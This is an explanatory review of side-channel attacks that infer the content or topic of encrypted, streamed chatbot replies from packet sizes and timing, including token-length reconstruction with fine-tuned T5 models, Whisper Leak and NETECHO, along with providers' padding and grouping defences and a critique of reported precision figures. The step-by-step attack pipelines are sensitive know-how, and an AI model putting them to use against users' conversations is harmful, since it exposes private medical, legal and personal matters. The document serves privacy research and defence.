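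By the same calculation, random padding would add only about 16% to a 154.5-byte message, since it averages 24 bytes. Wei and colleagues report that it makes the token text alone five to eight times as large in this test. The random amounts typically differ from their average by about 14 bytes, which is enough to blur the difference between one short token and two, but probably not enough to conceal the long runs of correct guesses that REST sometimes produces. An eavesdropper who records several replies to the same question could also average out some of the randomness.

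Grouping adds no bytes but makes the text appear in larger, less frequent chunks. If each step takes 50 ms, grouping over 20 steps means one update per second. Easy text yields more tokens than hard text over those 20 steps, so the size of each chunk still reveals something about the reply. With REST, the attack still identified the question about half the time.

Wei and colleagues also propose packet splitting, in which the server sends the tokens from a step one at a time, spread over the step's duration. An eavesdropper could still count the packets in each interval, so the server would also have to limit their number and carry extra tokens over to later intervals. Like Carlini and Nasr's proposal to send tokens at a constant rate, this can delay the reply. Wei and colleagues did not test packet splitting.

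### A stricter definition of security

In *Wiretapping LLMs*, Soleimani and colleagues define security for these services in terms of indistinguishability, an idea from cryptography. In a typical definition of this kind, an attacker picks two messages and the system processes one of them, chosen at random. The system is secure only if the attacker can do no better than guess which one it processed.

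"When Speculation Spills Secrets" describes an attack that infers the sizes of individual tokens from a recorded trace, and whether the server generated them with an optimisation such as speculative decoding. The attack predicted users' private attributes with 71% to 92% accuracy on a vLLM service, and was somewhat less accurate on ChatGPT. The paper also examines defences that hide the leak to different degrees, and finds that they trade security against responsiveness and bandwidth.

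Indistinguishability is much harder to achieve than a low average score on 50 questions, because a defense fails if the attacker can tell even one pair of prompts apart. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, random padding and grouping clearly fall short of indistinguishability with REST. Padding every message to 1,024 bytes hides the sizes completely but, like sending tokens at a constant rate, leaves the number of packets visible. The scores of exactly 2% suggest that the classifier did not use this count, since it would score the same if every trace looked identical.

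## Token-length and topic attacks, and the defences providers deployed

In February 2024, Weiss and colleagues warned several companies about an attack that reads token lengths from packet sizes, and they made it public in March. The attack works just as well when a model writes one token at a time. In response, the companies changed how they sent replies to real users, and they had done so by the time Wei and colleagues tested padding on their own servers in late 2024.

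### Turning token lengths into sentences

A huge number of texts can have the same list of token lengths. For example, English has almost 800,000 ways to complete "She has a ... and a ..." with one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun. The attacker therefore needs to know which sentences a chatbot is likely to write. Chatbots make this easier by reusing the same phrases, especially at the start of a reply.

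The attack uses two copies of T5, a language model that Google designed for tasks such as translation. Weiss and colleagues trained them further to translate token lengths into English:

1. The attacker cuts the list of lengths into rough sentences. A token one character long is almost certainly punctuation, since even the word "a" normally comes with a leading space. Any piece shorter than ten tokens joins the next one.
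2. The first T5 model turns the opening piece into text. It specialises in opening sentences.
3. The second model handles each later piece. It also receives the attacker's guess at the previous sentence, so if that was about applying itch cream, the model will favour a sentence on how often to apply it.
4. Each model makes several guesses per piece, and the attacker keeps the one that the model considers most probable.

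The training data came from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers used another model to score how closely each guess matched the meaning of the real text. A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and anything above 0.5 counted as a success. They chose this threshold after asking 100 people whether reconstructed sentences captured the topic of the originals.

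On 10,000 test replies, the attack succeeded on 52.7% of opening sentences and scored above 0.9 on 27%. It succeeded on 38% of whole replies but scored above 0.9 on only 9% of them. (In their March 2024 preprint, Weiss and colleagues gave slightly higher figures for opening sentences, 54.5% and 28.9%.)

The threshold for success is generous enough to include these two guesses, which reveal the general subject but get the user's actual concern wrong. The attack guessed that alcohol can harm sleep patterns when the real sentence was about harm to liver function, and this scored 0.66. Another guess replaced "mental focus and productivity" with "weight loss and inflammation" and scored 0.53.

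The attack also depends on knowing how the target chatbot writes. When the researchers trained it on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's replies, it succeeded on only 5% of opening sentences. On topics outside UltraChat, the success rate was 28%.

On real traffic from the ChatGPT website, the attack succeeded on 38% of opening sentences, or 36% at times of day when the server sometimes grouped tokens. Microsoft's Copilot hid the lengths of the first two tokens, so the researchers trained a version of the attack to work without them. That version had a 41% success rate after training only on GPT-4's replies, though Copilot also ran on GPT-4. OpenAI's programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to reach its models, sent tokens in pairs. The success rate there was 17.7%, even with a version of the attack trained for paired tokens.

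### The first fixes

Weiss and colleagues examined 15 services. Ten leaked token lengths, three possibly did, and Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot did not. They suggested adding random padding, grouping tokens or sending each reply all at once. They report that the companies they contacted fixed their systems within a month, except for Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic, which did not answer repeated messages over six weeks.

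The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare chose random padding. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* explains that each message now includes an extra field, "p", filled with a random number of meaningless characters. In its example, the token " southern" gets two characters of padding and the token " a" gets 29, so the longer word is sent in the smaller message. Existing software can ignore the extra field, so customers did not have to change anything. Cloudflare added the padding to the models it runs itself and to a service that relays replies from other companies' models.

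Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. It also noted that the attacker has no original text to check a guess against, so a wrong sentence can look as plausible as a nearly perfect one.

### Whisper Leak

An eavesdropper does not need to reconstruct a conversation's text to learn its topic. McDonald and Bar Or tested this in 2025 with an attack they call Whisper Leak. Earlier fixes did not prevent it, partly because they did not cover every connection. According to Zhang and colleagues in *NETECHO*, OpenAI and others had padded their chat websites but not their APIs, and Whisper Leak used APIs.

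McDonald and Bar Or wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each, as background traffic. They added random extra spaces so that a server could not reuse a stored answer. They trained their classifiers on packet sizes and times, and held out 20 of the 100 phrasings for testing.

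The paper reports that the best classifier scored above 98% AUPRC on 17 models, but its results table shows 12 models above 98% and 17 above 97%. Packet sizes alone were enough for most of these scores. The lowest scores were for Amazon's Nova models (71% and 78%), a small Microsoft model (77%) and Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%).

Grouping tokens did not reliably protect a model. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and the attack still scored 99% against them. It scored 91% against Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six tokens per message, and 84% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55.

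Temperature had no statistically significant effect on topic classification in a test on GPT-4o, but it had a large effect when Wei and colleagues tried to identify individual questions. This is probably because a topic classifier relies less on the exact wording of a reply. More training data made the classifier more accurate, so an attacker with more traffic would presumably do better than in these tests.

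The target was fairly easy, though. Many of the 100 phrasings amount to "Is money laundering illegal?", and their answers are probably similar. The background questions ranged from rainbows to coding courses. The test doesn't show whether the classifier could distinguish a question about money laundering from one about tax evasion.

### Is the precision really 100%?

McDonald and Bar Or consider a mass-surveillance scenario with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. They estimate that, on 17 models, an attacker could find 20% of the money-laundering conversations with 100% precision.

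The estimate is an extrapolation from a much smaller test. If f is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × f).

Each test probably used about 2,343 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the 11,716 background questions. In the table of estimates, precision for four models drops from 100% at 20% recall to exactly 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm among about 2,343 unrelated conversations would produce this number, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,343) is 10.5%.

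"100%" therefore seems to mean no false alarms in about 2,343 tries. As in Carlini and Nasr's smaller tests, this does not rule out a false-alarm rate above zero. By a standard rule of thumb, the rate could be as high as 3/n after n tries without a false alarm, or one in 780 here. The attacker would then get nearly 13 false alarms for every 0.2 real finds, a precision of about 1.5%. If the repeated trials together covered all 11,716 background questions without a false alarm, the rate could still be as high as one in 3,900 and the precision as low as about 7%.

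These are worst cases, and the true precision could be far higher. The same result on 17 models makes it less likely that the rate is that bad on all of them, although every model received questions from the same list. The data don't show whether an eavesdropper would be right almost every time or one time in 60. The two researchers, both employed by Microsoft, advise a conservative reading. Microsoft also cautions in its blog post on the attack that the precision figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of data the team collected.

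An attacker does not have to rely on one conversation, however. Several flags for the same user would be much stronger evidence than one.

### The fixes of 2025

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences against classifiers that used both sizes and times. The table shows the AUPRC before and after.

| Defence | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini, hosted by Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
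| Groups of five tokens | GPT-4o mini, hosted by OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injected fake packets | GPT-4o mini, hosted by OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

For the padding test, the authors recorded real traffic with and without Microsoft's padding. They simulated the other two defences by altering recorded traces. They chose GPT-4o mini for this summary because the attack worked well on it and the defences did not. On most of the other models, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. The authors do not know why GPT-4o mini was different.

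Adding fake packets cut the score of classifiers that used only packet sizes from 90% to 72% on xAI's Grok 3 mini, but made no difference on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The fake packets also doubled or tripled the traffic.

Padding lowered the attack's AUPRC only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but McDonald and Bar Or judge that it probably makes the attack impractical for now. Their earlier estimates give this some support. In the main test, the attack on GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers scored 93.4% without any padding, and its estimated precision at 20% recall was only 1.5%. At 5% recall, however, the estimate was 100%, subject to the same doubts as before. They do not report precision for padded traffic, which would have been a more useful measure of the defence than AUPRC.

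The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied. The scores for the 28 models all predate these fixes.

OpenAI's fix adds random text to each streamed message in a field called "obfuscation". Microsoft says Azure later copied the idea, and that Mistral's version uses a field called "p", the name Cloudflare had used. According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a reference page for developers, the padding is on by default. Developers can turn it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. LangChain's *OpenAIClient.Chat.Completions.ChatCompletionStreamOptions* describes the same setting for OpenAI's older chat interface.

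### Padding that stops halfway

Many people use a model through another company's application, whose server receives the reply from the model provider and passes it to the user over a second connection. If the provider pads the first connection, the application usually discards the padding before forwarding the tokens. Someone on the user's wireless network can then see the token lengths despite the provider's padding.

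Zhang and colleagues examined seven common arrangements in October 2025 and found that only the chatbots OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves were fully protected. These combine padding with grouping, so an observer sees only packets of several thousand bytes. The researchers attacked the other six arrangements using medical and legal questions, with ten possible topics in each field, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

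| How the user reaches the model | Existing protection | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | None | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek's API | One to three tokens per packet | 94% | 89% |
| OpenAI's API, with GPT-4o | About two tokens per packet | 73% | 81% |
| Chatbot built on OpenAI's API | Grouping on the first connection only | 92% | 89% |
| Chatbot built on a padded server | Padding on the first connection only | 92% | 90% |
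| API of a vLLM server | One packet per decoding step | 87% | 86% |

The padded server was a simulation, because few providers padded their APIs. Zhang and colleagues list OpenAI's API as unpadded, so they may have recorded its traffic before OpenAI added padding in August.

These tests also distinguish the leak caused by token lengths from the one caused by generating several tokens at once. Using only the number of tokens that arrived together, the classifier identified 73% of medical topics and about 54% of legal topics on DeepSeek's services, which use multi-token prediction. On GPT-4o's API, it did no better than guessing with the same information. In the researchers' simulations, padding reduced the attack's success to roughly these levels. Padding could therefore protect GPT-4o's API fairly well but leave a service like DeepSeek's exposed.

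Another tested defence mixed in fake packets, which were copies of real ones. Adding one fake for every five real packets lowered the attack's accuracy by about two percentage points on average. With as many fake packets as real ones, accuracy fell to between 12% and 39%.

NETECHO rebuilds whole conversations, including the user's prompt. As an ordinary customer, the attacker first asks the victim's application thousands of similar questions and stores each conversation with its trace. Once the attacker has the victim's trace, a search model finds stored conversations with similar traces. A language model on the attacker's computer then writes a reply similar to those in the stored conversations, choosing only tokens whose lengths fit the victim's trace. A second model guesses the prompt. The attacker sends the guesses to the application, compares the new traces with the victim's and repeats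 the process up to three times.

The reported success rate is 95%, where success means at least 50% similarity to the real conversation. This overstates what the attack adds, because the stored conversations were already very similar to the victim's. Before any reconstruction, their average similarity across the paper's three measures, taken over prompts and replies, was about 69% on the medical data and 52% on the legal data.

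The legal replies are a better guide to whether the attack recovers wording. Their character-level similarity to the real text rose from 0.42 for the stored examples to 0.90 on DeepSeek's chatbot, so the attack does recover wording there. On OpenAI's API, where packets usually held two tokens, the similarity reached only 0.49.

Attacking 1,200 conversations took about $55 in queries and around 150 hours of GPU time. The harder requirement is that the attacker has to know which application the victim uses and be able to query it. A colleague could do this with a company's internal legal assistant, but an outsider might not be able to get an account.

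### A benchmark from 2026

The benchmark that Pouryousef and colleagues published in September 2026 contains 60,000 conversations with models on their own server, but only 60 different prompts, ten in each of six categories. The abstract gives a mean accuracy of 76.7% for sorting prompts into these categories. The detailed results give 67.4% for unseen prompts when the classifier used both the sizes and times of the reply packets, and 55.4% when it used times alone. The researchers did not test padding.

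The size of the user's message alone identified the category 51.7% of the time, because some kinds of request tend to be longer than others. The padding that Cloudflare and OpenAI describe applies to streamed replies, so it does not hide the size of the user's message.

Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded encrypted traffic from teams of AI agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task. A classifier used this traffic to identify which of ten kinds of task a team was working on, and was right about 85% of the time. Without packet sizes or data volume, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, which suggests that padding would hide only part of what the agents were doing.
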